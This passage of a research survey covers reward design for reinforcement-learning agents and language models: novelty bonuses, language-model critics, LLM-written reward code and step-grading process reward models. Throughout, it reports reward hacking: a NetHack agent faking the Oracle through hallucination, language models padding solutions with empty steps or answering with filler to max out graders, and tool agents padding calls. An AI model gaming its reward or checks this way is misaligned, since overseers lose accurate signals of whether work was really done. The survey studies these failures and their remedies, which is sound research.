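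A dynamics bonus had a similar effect in Pong. OpenAI reports that a curious agent playing against the game's built-in opponent tried to prolong the game instead of winning it. Returning the ball is good play, but the agent earned its bonus by keeping the rally going. When one agent controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the game emulator malfunctioned.

### Remedies for novelty bonuses

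**Learning progress.** Instead of paying for error, a designer can pay for the reduction in error:

bonus = expected error of the previous model − error of the current model

For the coin flip, a trained model's error is 0.25 both before and after an update, so a bonus for reducing error is zero. The idea of such a bonus dates from 1991, but Burda and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding to run at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) reduces the computation by training a second network to predict the logarithm of the previous model's error, which avoids storing and rerunning old models.

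A test of learning-progress rewards on mountain car divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited. A noisy version added an action that froze the car and showed random numbers. With noise, coverage fell from 76.5% to 67.0% under learning progress, from 45.5% to 28.0% under random network distillation (RND), and from 91.2% to 61.0% under a bonus based on disagreement among several dynamics models. Learning progress gave the highest coverage with noise, but several other methods gave higher coverage without it. Learning progress also rewards the agent for learning anything predictable, whether or not it helps with the task.

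**Subtracting estimated noise.** Mavor-Parker and colleagues train the dynamics model to predict both the next observation and how much it will vary:

bonus = squared error − η × predicted variance

With η = 1, the reward for the coin flip is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, agents with this bonus did better than all the alternatives when the random photographs were available. Without the photographs, agents that used RND or inverse-dynamics features did better.

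The method's weakness is its variance estimate, which is least reliable in unfamiliar places, where the agent most needs a correct bonus. The method also has to learn what is noise before it can subtract it. In a test by Hou and colleagues using images of digits, the bonus took about 400 training steps to reach zero on both predictable and random transitions, compared with about 150 for learning progress. Until then, the bonus was higher for random transitions, so an agent would temporarily have favoured them.

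**Paying once per episode.** Another approach is to remember what the agent has already seen in the current episode. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) describes an earlier method, NovelD, that pays only for the first visit to a state in each episode. Savinov and colleagues use a looser rule that also deals with the television. They train a network to judge whether the agent could get from one observation to another in a few steps, and compare each new observation with those in memory:

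bonus = α(β − C)

Here C is close to 1 if the new observation is easy to reach from something in memory and close to 0 if it isn't, α sets the size of the bonus, and β sets its sign. A new channel is only one step from the previous one, so it should earn little. Savinov and colleagues note that β can bias the agent toward longer or shorter episodes. At β = 0.5, familiar places have a negative bonus, which gives the agent a reason to end the episode early. For episodes that could vary in length, they preferred β = 1, which keeps the bonus from going below zero.

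Rewarding each new state only once prevents the agent from earning more by circling the same loop, but the agent may still delay finishing. With a task reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces the discounted reward by about 0.01. If every new state gives a bonus larger than that, the agent earns more by touring the whole map before going to the goal. The memory of visited states also starts empty in each episode, so the same tour earns the bonuses again. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) encourages this deliberately, with an episodic bonus designed to make the agent "repeatedly revisit all states in its environment".

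Some first visits are also not useful. *Go Beyond Imagination* gives the example of an empty dead end, which the agent can predict without walking down it, and proposes a bonus that gives no reward for exploring it. Other researchers use language models to judge which discoveries matter. Still others, including Forbes and colleagues, convert the bonus to potential-based form.

A bonus can also fade too much. In *Self-supervised network distillation*, Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) found that RND's bonus barely responds to small changes in a scene and disappears as the predictor adapts. They train the target network too, which makes it harder for the predictor to copy, so the bonus lasts longer.

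### Novelty bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have used these ideas to train language models on problems with checkable answers. Training on such problems tends to make a model's answers more alike, so the model may stop trying approaches that would solve harder problems. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses based on RND, differences in meaning between answers, and the model's internal activations, among others. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) uses a prediction error similar to RND's to steer the model towards unfamiliar ideas as it writes.

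Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting similar solutions, but their method put most solutions into the same few groups, so the counts said little about novelty. They then rewarded answers that the model itself found improbable:

bonus = −(1/T) × (sum of the log probabilities of the answer's T tokens)

This bonus falls as training makes an answer more likely. But Dai and colleagues warn that a model can also earn it by writing improbable nonsense, which is a form of reward hacking. They limited the bonus to a fraction of the task reward and reduced its weight during training. Average accuracy on four sets of maths problems was 48.2% both without a bonus and with a bonus of constant weight. It reached 50.6% when they kept the weight high at first and then cut it sharply.

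Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, applied RND to the language model's internal activations. When every answer could receive the novelty bonus, training became unstable, because the model could raise its reward "simply by generating novel garbage". They therefore gave the bonus only to correct answers, which removed the direct reward for garbage. Accuracy was still slightly lower than with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, and no bonus. The model also did worse on tests of general knowledge and other skills than it had before training. The maths reward couldn't correct this because it didn't measure those skills.

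The proposed remedy is to give the novelty bonus to separate "explorer" models. A "student" model then learns from a selection of their correct solutions before training on correctness alone. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems, with the same number of reinforcement learning updates in every trained column.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | DAPO with novelty bonus | Separate explorers and student |
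|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4% | 45.6% | 45.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.1% | 62.6% | 62.2% | 66.5% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 28.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 34.8% |

Dai and colleagues show that a bonus given directly to the final model can also help. They used a different bonus, phased it out, and started from a model with less previous training. Any of these differences could explain their result, but no experiment separates them. The explorer method also depends on a reliable way to discard bad solutions. Punjwani and Goldblum check the final answer, the length and whether the text gets stuck in a loop, but not whether the reasoning is sound. The bonus tended to make the explorers' reasoning support their answers less well, although this effect was mild by the final round.

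When no rule can check the answer, a novelty bonus may make another critic's mistakes easier to find, because it pushes the policy towards unfamiliar answers, and a reward model is less trustworthy on answers unlike those it learned from. When choosing the best of several answers, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore treats a high RND-style error as a reason to distrust the reward model's score, rather than a reason to reward the answer.

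## What happens when language or vision models score agents in games and robotics?

A novelty bonus doesn't depend on the task, but language and vision models have learned enough from text and images to recognise that picking up a key is progress when a door is locked. Researchers turn this knowledge into a reward in four main ways:

- An embedding score compares what the agent did with what an instruction asks. One network turns the instruction into a list of numbers, and another turns the agent's recent camera or screen images into a list of the same length. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
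- A distilled preference score starts with a language model that reads pairs of short descriptions of game events and picks the one that shows more progress. A small network learns to predict these choices and supplies the reward, because the language model is too slow to judge every step. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, found that theirs could usually label no more than 0.04% of what the agent observed.
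- A success verdict comes from a vision-language model that watches a video of an attempt and answers yes or no to whether the agent completed the task.
- Reward code is a program that a language model writes from a description of the task. The program then computes the reward without the language model.

### Similarity to an instruction

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested embedding scores in three games where task rewards are rare. The games were Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft; Montezuma's Revenge; and a Minigrid task in which the agent must visit objects in a set order across nine small rooms. Each agent had a written walkthrough, which for Montezuma's Revenge contained 97 instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder".

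At each step, the critic compares the agent's behaviour with the current instruction and gives a reward equal to their similarity. Once the rewards for that instruction add up to 2, the critic moves on to the next one. The agent can therefore advance through the walkthrough without following it. If a wrong movement scores 0.5, repeating it for four steps is enough to reach the next instruction.

Huang and colleagues tested two critics of this type. Pixl2R uses only the latest frame, while ELLM− uses a recent stretch of play. For comparison, they trained agents with a novelty bonus called DEIR. Each score below combines an agent's success rates on a game's subtasks, so scores can be compared within a column but not between columns. In cells with two numbers, the first is for Pixl2R and the second is for ELLM−.

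| Added to the task reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity score | 0.142 / 0.150 | 12.4 / 19.4 | 9.4 / 10.8 |
| Similarity score and novelty bonus | 0.176 / 0.178 | 17.3 / 30.9 | 10.4 / 11.8 |

Agents did worse with either critic than with the novelty bonus in all three games. They also did worse than with no added reward, although the gap was tiny for ELLM− in Montezuma's Revenge. Adding a critic to the novelty bonus helped very slightly in Montezuma's Revenge but made performance much worse in the other two games.

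The Minigrid result is the most informative because factors other than the critic affected the results in the other two environments. In Crafter, the walkthrough was part of the problem. It gave a fixed route to a diamond and didn't cover what to do when zombies attacked, so even an accurate critic would have rewarded agents for following bad advice. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained for only 8 million frames, while mastering the game takes about a billion, so they were all near the bottom of the scale.

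To find out what the critics were approving, Huang and colleagues altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions. They played recordings backwards and changed "do" to "do not" in instructions. They also joined two pairs, then swapped the order or cut off half in either the recording or the instruction, but not both. The altered pairs still got high scores. Some of these scores are correct, because an agent that completes two tasks has still followed a shortened instruction that mentions only one. But a high score for doing what the instruction forbids is plainly a mistake. The problem remained even though the researchers had trained the critics to reject similar altered pairs.

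Zheng and colleagues found a related weakness in a score for the dungeon game NetHack that takes less compute. The score adds up the word vectors in each text and compares the sums. They told one agent to collect gold but not kill monsters, and another to kill monsters but not collect gold, yet the two behaved almost identically. When a language model instead labelled game events as helpful or unhelpful for each goal, the agents' behaviour differed as intended.

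During training in Montezuma's Revenge, Huang and colleagues' agents collected reward across large areas of the screen, even for falling off cliffs. They tended to settle on the easiest movement that brought any reward, such as moving in one direction, instead of the harder, well-timed actions that the instructions called for. The critic scores the easy movement as if it followed the instruction, and because it gives reward at every step, the agent can be rewarded for the same error several times.

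The critics had done much better on test recordings of expert play, where about 98% of their approvals in Crafter were correct. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to agents getting into situations that the experts' recordings don't contain. Rare success would also lower the share of approvals that are correct, even if the critic's error rates stayed the same. Suppose a critic accepts 97% of correct attempts and 1% of wrong ones. If half of all attempts are correct, 99% of its approvals are correct. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct, as may well happen early in training, that share falls to about 9%.

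### Undeserved rewards and missed rewards

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives, in which the critic fails to reward a correct action. They treat the critic's score as an estimate h(s) of the best return available from state s, whose true value is V*(s). A false positive makes h too high, and a false negative makes it too low. Using earlier work on heuristics in reinforcement learning, they show that the error from learning with h is at most a multiple of the sum of two discounted totals:

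- how far h falls below V* along the best policy's path
- how far h rises above the best value in the modified task (the one that includes the critic's reward) along the agent's own path

The total for the agent's path can't be positive if h is "pessimistic", which means that in every state

h(s) ≤ the highest value, over all actions, of [reward + γ × expected h(next state)]

A single overestimate breaks this condition. The total then has no simple limit because it depends on which states the agent visits, and an agent that learns to visit overrated states keeps increasing it. A missed reward doesn't attract the agent in this way.

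This feedback loop is the most convincing part of the argument, but the mathematics doesn't establish that false positives are worse. False negatives increase the total for the best policy's path, and that total is largest when the critic misses everything. An upper bound also describes only the worst case.

The pessimism condition doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of error either. Huang and colleagues set h to zero in every state that doesn't complete an instruction. The next instruction usually takes more than one step, so h is positive in the state that completes an instruction and zero in every state that can follow it. With no task reward in between, this violates the condition even if the critic makes no mistakes. Huang and colleagues also assume that specific states mark the completion of each instruction, and they concede that some readers may find this assumption too strong.

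The simulations are better evidence. Huang and colleagues built critics that read the game's internal state, which let the researchers add errors deliberately. One critic failed to reward a certain percentage of the subgoals. Another rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 in the same percentage of locations on the map. The undeserved rewards reduced the final score more than the missing ones did. But the same percentage can produce different numbers of errors. In a game with 20 subgoals and 1,000 locations, 10% would mean two missing rewards but 100 undeserved ones.

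Another simulation measured how often agents got through three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. With the task reward and an RND bonus, they succeeded every time. When the researchers added a critic that also rewarded getting near a subgoal, success fell to 73.3%. With a critic that ignored the order of the instructions, it fell to 16.7%. Those agents kept trying to follow the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without the key they needed to open it.

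Huang and colleagues treat an agent with no critic as one whose critic misses everything, and conclude that false negatives are less harmful than false positives. That agent didn't need the critic because its novelty bonus was enough to solve the task. Without a novelty bonus, agents always failed without a critic and always succeeded with a perfect one, so missing every reward did as much harm as any error could. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that false positives are worse when the agent has another way to find the goal. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their choice of very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

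### A one-time reward above a threshold

The proposed remedy is a reward called BiMI, short for Binary Mutual Information:

reward = max(pass − p, 0)

Here pass is 1 if the similarity reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and p is the proportion of steps on which the previous version of the policy passed for the same instruction. If that version passed on 30% of steps, the reward for a pass is 0.7. The critic gives this reward only once per instruction.

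Giving the reward only once stops the agent from collecting it again through repeated approval. The other two steps are meant to reduce mistaken approval: the threshold ignores weak matches, and subtracting p discounts an instruction that the critic approves too readily. Huang and colleagues set the threshold using only correct pairs, aiming to accept at least 90% of them. This limits false negatives but doesn't guarantee a limit on how many wrong trajectories pass.

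| Added to the task reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 / 0.156 | 37.5 / 33.6 | 8.0 / 9.4 |
| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 / 0.279 | 57.7 / 56.2 | 11.0 / 13.1 |

Averaged over the three games, BiMI improved on the original scores by 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM−, with most of the gain coming from Minigrid. On its own, BiMI still did worse than the novelty bonus in every game. Together, the two clearly beat the novelty bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge and roughly matched it in Minigrid.

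In Crafter, BiMI made both critics worse, while a one-time binary reward without the subtraction made them slightly better. Huang and colleagues explain that a Crafter player has to repeat some actions, such as drinking water, to stay alive. These actions earned frequent approval because the agent needed to repeat them, but subtracting p penalised them anyway.

### Language-model preferences in NetHack

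Language models have been more successful as critics in NetHack, where on-screen messages describe many of the events. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, had the language model Llama 2 compare messages from 500,000 pairs of game screens. They trained a reward model on its choices, set the reward for the lower-scoring half of messages to zero, and used the following formula for the rest:

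reward = score / N³

N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself. Motif also made significant progress on the tasks of reaching the dungeon's third and fourth levels, while agents with an RND bonus never succeeded.

One plausible reason for the contrast with Huang and colleagues' results is that the game has already registered the event described in a message such as "The door opens." The critic only has to judge whether the event is useful, not whether it happened.

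Dividing by N³ also matters because it limits the reward for repetition. The second appearance of a message earns an eighth of the original reward and the third a twenty-seventh, so even endless repetition adds only about 20% to the first reward. Without the division, Klissarov and colleagues' agent got stuck in loops. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, which is sensible advice for a player, but this agent kept seeking out these items even though it had no actions for using them. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the word-vector score performed well with the same division but had a success rate of zero on three tasks without it.

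### Hallucinating the Oracle

The division by N³ offered no protection when the mistake was in the task reward. In one NetHack task, the agent earns 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. With the task reward and the language-model bonus together, Klissarov and colleagues' agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts, on a task where no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But when the researchers watched it play, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

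1. Survive for thousands of steps until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the agent hallucinate.
3. Find another monster and stay near it without attacking, even if it attacks.
4. Wait while the hallucination changes the monster's appearance, until it looks like the Oracle.

The environment's own success check then marked the task complete, because it tested only whether a character next to the agent looked like the Oracle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the check as "blind to the hallucination". The mistaken approval came from this hand-written rule, which was supposed to detect real completion, and not from the language model.

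The bonus did not draw the agent away from the task reward, which had a weight of 10 compared with 0.1 for the bonus. Training with the bonus produced an agent that could fight and survive long enough to discover the flaw, which agents trained on the task reward alone never found. The bonus may also have led the agent towards the trick more directly, since the highest-rated messages included offers to eat a corpse.

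Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because each reward led to acceptable behaviour on its own but the combination did not. When they reworded the prompt to Llama 2 without changing its meaning, the agent instead learned to go down through the dungeon and find the real Oracle. When they kept the original prompt but corrected the check so that success didn't count while the agent was hallucinating, the agent still solved the task, though less often.

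### Reward code written by a language model

When a language model writes the reward as code, the designers can read the rule before training starts, but the rule can still reward the wrong behavior. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for nine Minigrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks. In one Minigrid task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the functions for this task gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

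At the study's discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.02 at every step forever adds up to 2 after discounting. An agent moving in circles collects less because turning gives no reward, but a wide circle still yields more than a task reward of 1. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus for a milestone, such as picking up the key, avoids this accumulation, although it can still change which route gives the most reward.

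They call this failure "reward flooding". The other common failure was code that misused the environment's interface, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. Such code can reward the wrong behaviour from the first step. When the prompt described the interface in full, every function passed an automatic check for these errors.

Code from a single request was unreliable. On the key-and-door task, it raised the average success rate from 2.3% to 58.3%, but the standard deviation across runs was 47.3 percentage points. On a lava-avoidance task, it lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%.

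Wang and colleagues therefore tried giving the language model feedback from short training runs. If an agent's average reward was above 0.5 but its success rate was below 20%, they warned the model about possible reward hacking and had it rewrite the code. After up to three rounds of feedback on this and other problems, success on the key-and-door task reached 97.6%. On a task called KeyCorridor, it rose to 86.7%, compared with 31.2% for code from a single request.

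Much of the gain may have come from telling the language model about common failures in advance. With this general advice but no specific warnings, rewritten code reached 87.6% and 70.7% on the same two tasks. When single-request code and rewritten code had the same advice, none of six comparisons between them remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The warning can also be wrong, because an agent with a high reward and few successes may still be learning. In a small rerun with three runs per condition, removing the check for high reward with few successes raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

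### Success verdicts for robots

A robot's attempts are slow and expensive, which limits how much trial and error it can do. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated extra attempts with a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action. A vision-language model then judged which of these attempts had succeeded. The tasks included stacking blocks, opening books and wiping marks off a whiteboard.

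The researchers first trained the judge on videos of real attempts labelled as successes or failures. They tested it on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand, asking for a direct yes or no. It accepted 8 of the 18 failures and rejected 7 of the 22 successes, so about a third of the attempts it accepted were failures. They then changed the rule to accept an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report that this substantially reduced false positives.

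A stricter threshold usually rejects more real successes as well. That matters little here, because the video model can produce 500 attempts for each type of task in a round, and the robot needs only the good ones.

VLAW uses the judge's verdict to filter attempts, rather than as a reward for reinforcement learning. The robot's policy learns by supervised training to copy the accepted attempts and ignores the rest. It therefore gains nothing by repeating an approved action or prolonging an attempt, but it does copy any failures that the judge mistakenly accepts. There were only two rounds of training, so the policy had little opportunity to learn behavior that fools the judge. Guo and colleagues mention another robot model, π*0.6 (2025), that also learns from batches of attempts through a supervised objective.

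A better judge can't correct errors in the video model. When Guo and colleagues trained the video model on expert demonstrations, it predicted success for 11 of 20 interactions that had failed in reality. Even a perfect judge of the video would have approved these, much as the NetHack check approved a monster that looked like the Oracle. After they also trained the model on the robot's own attempts, including failures, it made this mistake in only 1 of 20 cases.

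After two rounds, average success on the real robot rose from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy that copied only its real successes. Guo and colleagues measured these rates by the physical outcome, such as whether the block stayed on the stack, so the improvement doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts.

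## What happens when a model grades each step of a solution?

A correctness reward gives a language model nothing for a wrong answer to a maths problem, even if nineteen of its twenty steps were sound. A process reward model (PRM) can reward the sound steps and give the bad one a low score. But if the training algorithm adds the step scores together, the model can increase its total reward by writing more steps.

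### Training a step grader

Human labels for individual steps are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced an automatic method that needs only the correct final answers:

1. A language model writes step-by-step solutions to problems with known answers.
2. A second model, the "completer", starts from each partial solution and finishes it several times.
3. Each step gets a label based on these completions. Under "hard estimation", the step counts as good if any completion reaches the correct answer. Under "soft estimation", the label is the share of completions that do.
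4. The PRM learns to predict the label from the problem and the solution so far.

Gao and colleagues used hard estimation with eight completions per step. This labelling is generous because a step counts as "good" if any of the eight succeeds. A completer with a one-in-five chance of success from some point will succeed at least once in eight attempts with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. A "good" label therefore shows that the solution can still reach the correct answer, but it doesn't show that the step helped.

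They then trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the following return:

return = sum of step scores + 5 (if the final answer is correct) − KL penalty

Each step score is the PRM's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the step is good. No step can lower the sum.

### "Ready" and "nothing"

The training algorithm was PPO, and the test was MATH, a standard set of competition problems. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

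| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and a learned score for the whole solution | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and normalised step scores, after two epochs | 29.7% |
| Correct answer and normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.4% |

After training with step scores added, the model performed worse than before. The 11.2% figure comes from the first epoch because performance fell in later ones. Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had done, only delayed the decline.

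One of the trained model's solutions shows what it had learned. The problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, ...

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| "Understand pattern." | 0.98 |
| "Find known numbers." | 0.97 |
| "Establish formula." | 0.96 |
| "Plug numbers into formula." | 0.94 |
| "Solve." | 0.93 |
| (many more steps) | |
| "ready" | 0.12 |
| "nothing" | 0.13 |

The solution's return was 146.42. Its first five steps calculate nothing and would fit almost any sequence problem, but together they earn 4.78, nearly as much as a correct answer. After that, repeating steps worth 0.1 to 0.2 each adds another 5 every 25 to 50 steps. Since no step can score above 1, the solution must have had at least 142 steps. If most of them scored about 0.15, it had more than 900.

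The KL penalty didn't prevent this, although its coefficient of 0.1 was 100 times the one in *DeepSeek-R1*. A reward of 0.12 for a step outweighs the penalty until training has made that step about 3.3 times as likely as it was under the original model, since 0.1 × ln 3.3 ≈ 0.12. Language models readily continue a repetitive list, so the original model may already have given such steps a fair probability once the list had started.

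Gao and colleagues checked the explanation without further training. They padded correct solutions, either by adding nonsense steps such as "Step done" and "Step end" or by repeating a step from the middle. Both kinds of padded solution received far higher returns than the originals. The final answers were unchanged, so the difference came entirely from the step scores. A fixed penalty for each step did not reliably remove the advantage.

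The copied middle step earns repeated approval, while "Step done" earns mistaken approval as often as the model writes it.

### Why an empty step passes

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides step labels into those that measure a step's value, meaning the chance of reaching the correct answer from there, and those that measure whether the step itself is correct. An empty step does well on both because it leaves the chance of success roughly unchanged and makes no claim that could be false. A grader that has learned to spot wrong steps would therefore find no error to justify rejecting it.

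This explains the 0.98 for "Understand pattern" better than the 0.12 for "ready". A score of 0.12 means the PRM rated the step as probably bad, but because stopping earns 0, the agent still gains reward by adding the step. The exploit therefore comes partly from the grader's blind spot and partly from the designers' choice to use a probability as a reward without penalizing steps that score below some threshold.

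The blind spot is easier to see when the PRM is the only reward. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult US mathematics competition. One of their graders had learned to find the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score any step received. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

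Their other grader estimated the chance of success, and the reward was its score for the last step. This time the model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. On a later year's problems, rewording lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's average was 0.246. By this measure, 43% of the gain came from wording. The other 57% remained after rewording, even though almost none of the answers were correct.

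The low accuracy is weak evidence about how much ability the training destroyed, because these problems were very hard for such a small model and there was no comparison run with a correctness reward. The gap between reward and accuracy is much stronger evidence that the grader's scores had stopped tracking correct reasoning.

### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

When researchers use a process reward model to choose the best of several finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out that training normally uses the sum of the step scores instead, and they blame this mismatch for most of the reward hacking.

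Padding a solution with extra steps can raise the sum of its step scores but can never raise the minimum. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, so the sum is 2.6 and the minimum is 0.8. Ten more steps at 0.95 raise the sum to 12.1 and leave the minimum at 0.8. If the ten added steps are instead filler like "ready", scoring 0.12 each, the sum still rises to 3.8, but the minimum falls to 0.12.

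The choice also changes which steps the algorithm reinforces. Cheng and colleagues show a nine-step answer from their own training, in which three steps plan the solution and six carry it out, with several mistakes. Their grader can give negative scores. Under the sum, each step's credit is the total from that step to the end:

| Steps | Credit under the sum |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (planning) | 2.54, 1.57, 0.82 |
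| 4 to 9 (solving) | −0.17, −1.07, −0.54, −1.24, −0.54, −0.32 |

Training on these numbers makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Stopping after the third step would have returned 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt. When credit is based on the minimum, every step gets a negative value, and the first wrong step gets the largest reduction.

To put this into practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

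weighted score = score × e^(−score/T) / (sum of e^(−score/T) over all steps)

As T approaches 0, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and the other weights approach 0, so the ordinary sum of the weighted scores approaches the lowest step score. The experiments used T = 0.1 and left the rest of the training code unchanged.

With the plain sum, training of a 7-billion-parameter maths model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five sets of maths problems had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training also collapsed when the model received an additional correctness reward on some problems. This grader had learned from human labels, so generous automatic labelling can't fully explain what happened to Gao and colleagues. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps.

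| Reward (7-billion-parameter maths model) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Correct answer only | 48.3% |
| Step scores only, using the minimum | 49.3% |
| Step scores on all problems, correct answers on a tenth of them | 53.3% |

The combination's lead in the last row is less reliable than it looks because it comes almost entirely from one test of 40 questions, on which the combination scored 82.5% and the other two rewards 60.0%. On the other four tests, the three rewards' average scores are within a point of one another. The combination also led on two other base models, but by only 2.0 and 2.7 points over the next best reward.

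### What the minimum leaves open

The figures for step scores alone come from the best checkpoint saved during training, and the model's performance later fell. At about training step 270, the reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on the PRM. The model had begun to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. They attribute this to the PRM processing text from left to right and scoring each step without using later ones, so that the score for a harmless opening can't reflect that it will be the entire answer.

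This is nearly the same failure as the lone opening sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, which also used the lowest step score. When the reward is the sum of the step scores, another step can always add to it. Using the minimum removes this reward for repetition, but another step can then only lower the reward or leave it unchanged, so the safest solution is one harmless step. The minimum also doesn't correct a grader that approves an empty answer.

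Other details of the algorithm can reward strange lengths. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline from every step, which penalised solutions with more steps. Their software treated a blank line as the start of a new step, so the model stopped writing blank lines and produced its whole solution as one step. The grader could no longer check the reasoning step by step.

A correctness reward doesn't catch everything either. In a run that combined this reward with step scores, the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores. At training step 361, the model first produced long, highly repetitive answers with correct results, and the rule-based checker accepted them. Training collapsed four steps later. Giving such answers a reward of zero helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

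### Current practice

Some developers have responded by avoiding learned step graders altogether. *DeepSeek-R1* cites reward hacking, the computation needed to retrain reward models, and the complexity this adds to training. Retraining matters because a policy that has found a flaw in a grader will keep exploiting it until someone updates the grader. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes further reasons from the DeepSeek report, which says that in general reasoning it is hard to define a step or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It also quotes the report's claim that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Cheng and colleagues' results support that claim for PRMs used alone, but their combined runs show that a small share of checked answers can delay reward hacking for a useful length of time.

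Liu and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider literature that PRMs often beat whole-answer graders at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and rewards for the whole answer sometimes do better. A grader used for selection scores only what an ordinary model wrote, while training changes the model's output in whatever direction raises the score.

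Much of the work on step rewards in 2026 concerns agents that use tools, such as search engines, databases or a computer's command line. Here a step is usually a turn or a tool call. Padding is just as easy in this setting, and even a reward without a learned critic can encourage it. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a rule rewarded a chemistry agent for making the calls on a reference list but did not penalize extra ones. The agent averaged 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of episodes it ran out of calls before giving an answer. When the rule also accounted for the number of unnecessary calls, the average fell to 3.06 and every episode ended with an answer.

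Scores from a language model have also caused milder harm. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) replaced one reward per conversation with a score for each turn, given by the same model that simulated the user and the tools. Performance on multi-turn tasks fell from 35.62 to 33.00, while results on two other sets of tasks hardly changed. The formula, part of a design the paper calls naive, gave even a turn with a neutral score of 0 an advantage of 0.5, so training reinforced turns that had achieved nothing.

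Nobody seems to have counted how often step rewards go wrong, but recent designs show that researchers expect it. Several limit the reward for tool use in advance:

- *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) pays 0.1 per valid tool call up to a total of 1, to discourage meaningless repetition. Success earns 1 and failure −1, so a failed attempt with ten calls still does worse than a success with none.
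- *LexiHorizon* (2026) stops increasing its bonus after 30 calls and pays it only if the answer also earned reward.
- *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) pays once for each distinct combination of tool and arguments, and ignores calls that only read information.

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents for programming and command-line work. They divide each attempt into stages, such as finding a bug or testing a repair, and check whether each stage met its goal, using code for some checks and an LLM judge for the rest. They warn that an agent could satisfy the judge with "ritualistic behaviors", such as running the same test several times to look as if it were repeatedly fixing and retrying. They therefore penalise these habits with a separate set of rules, which can never add reward.

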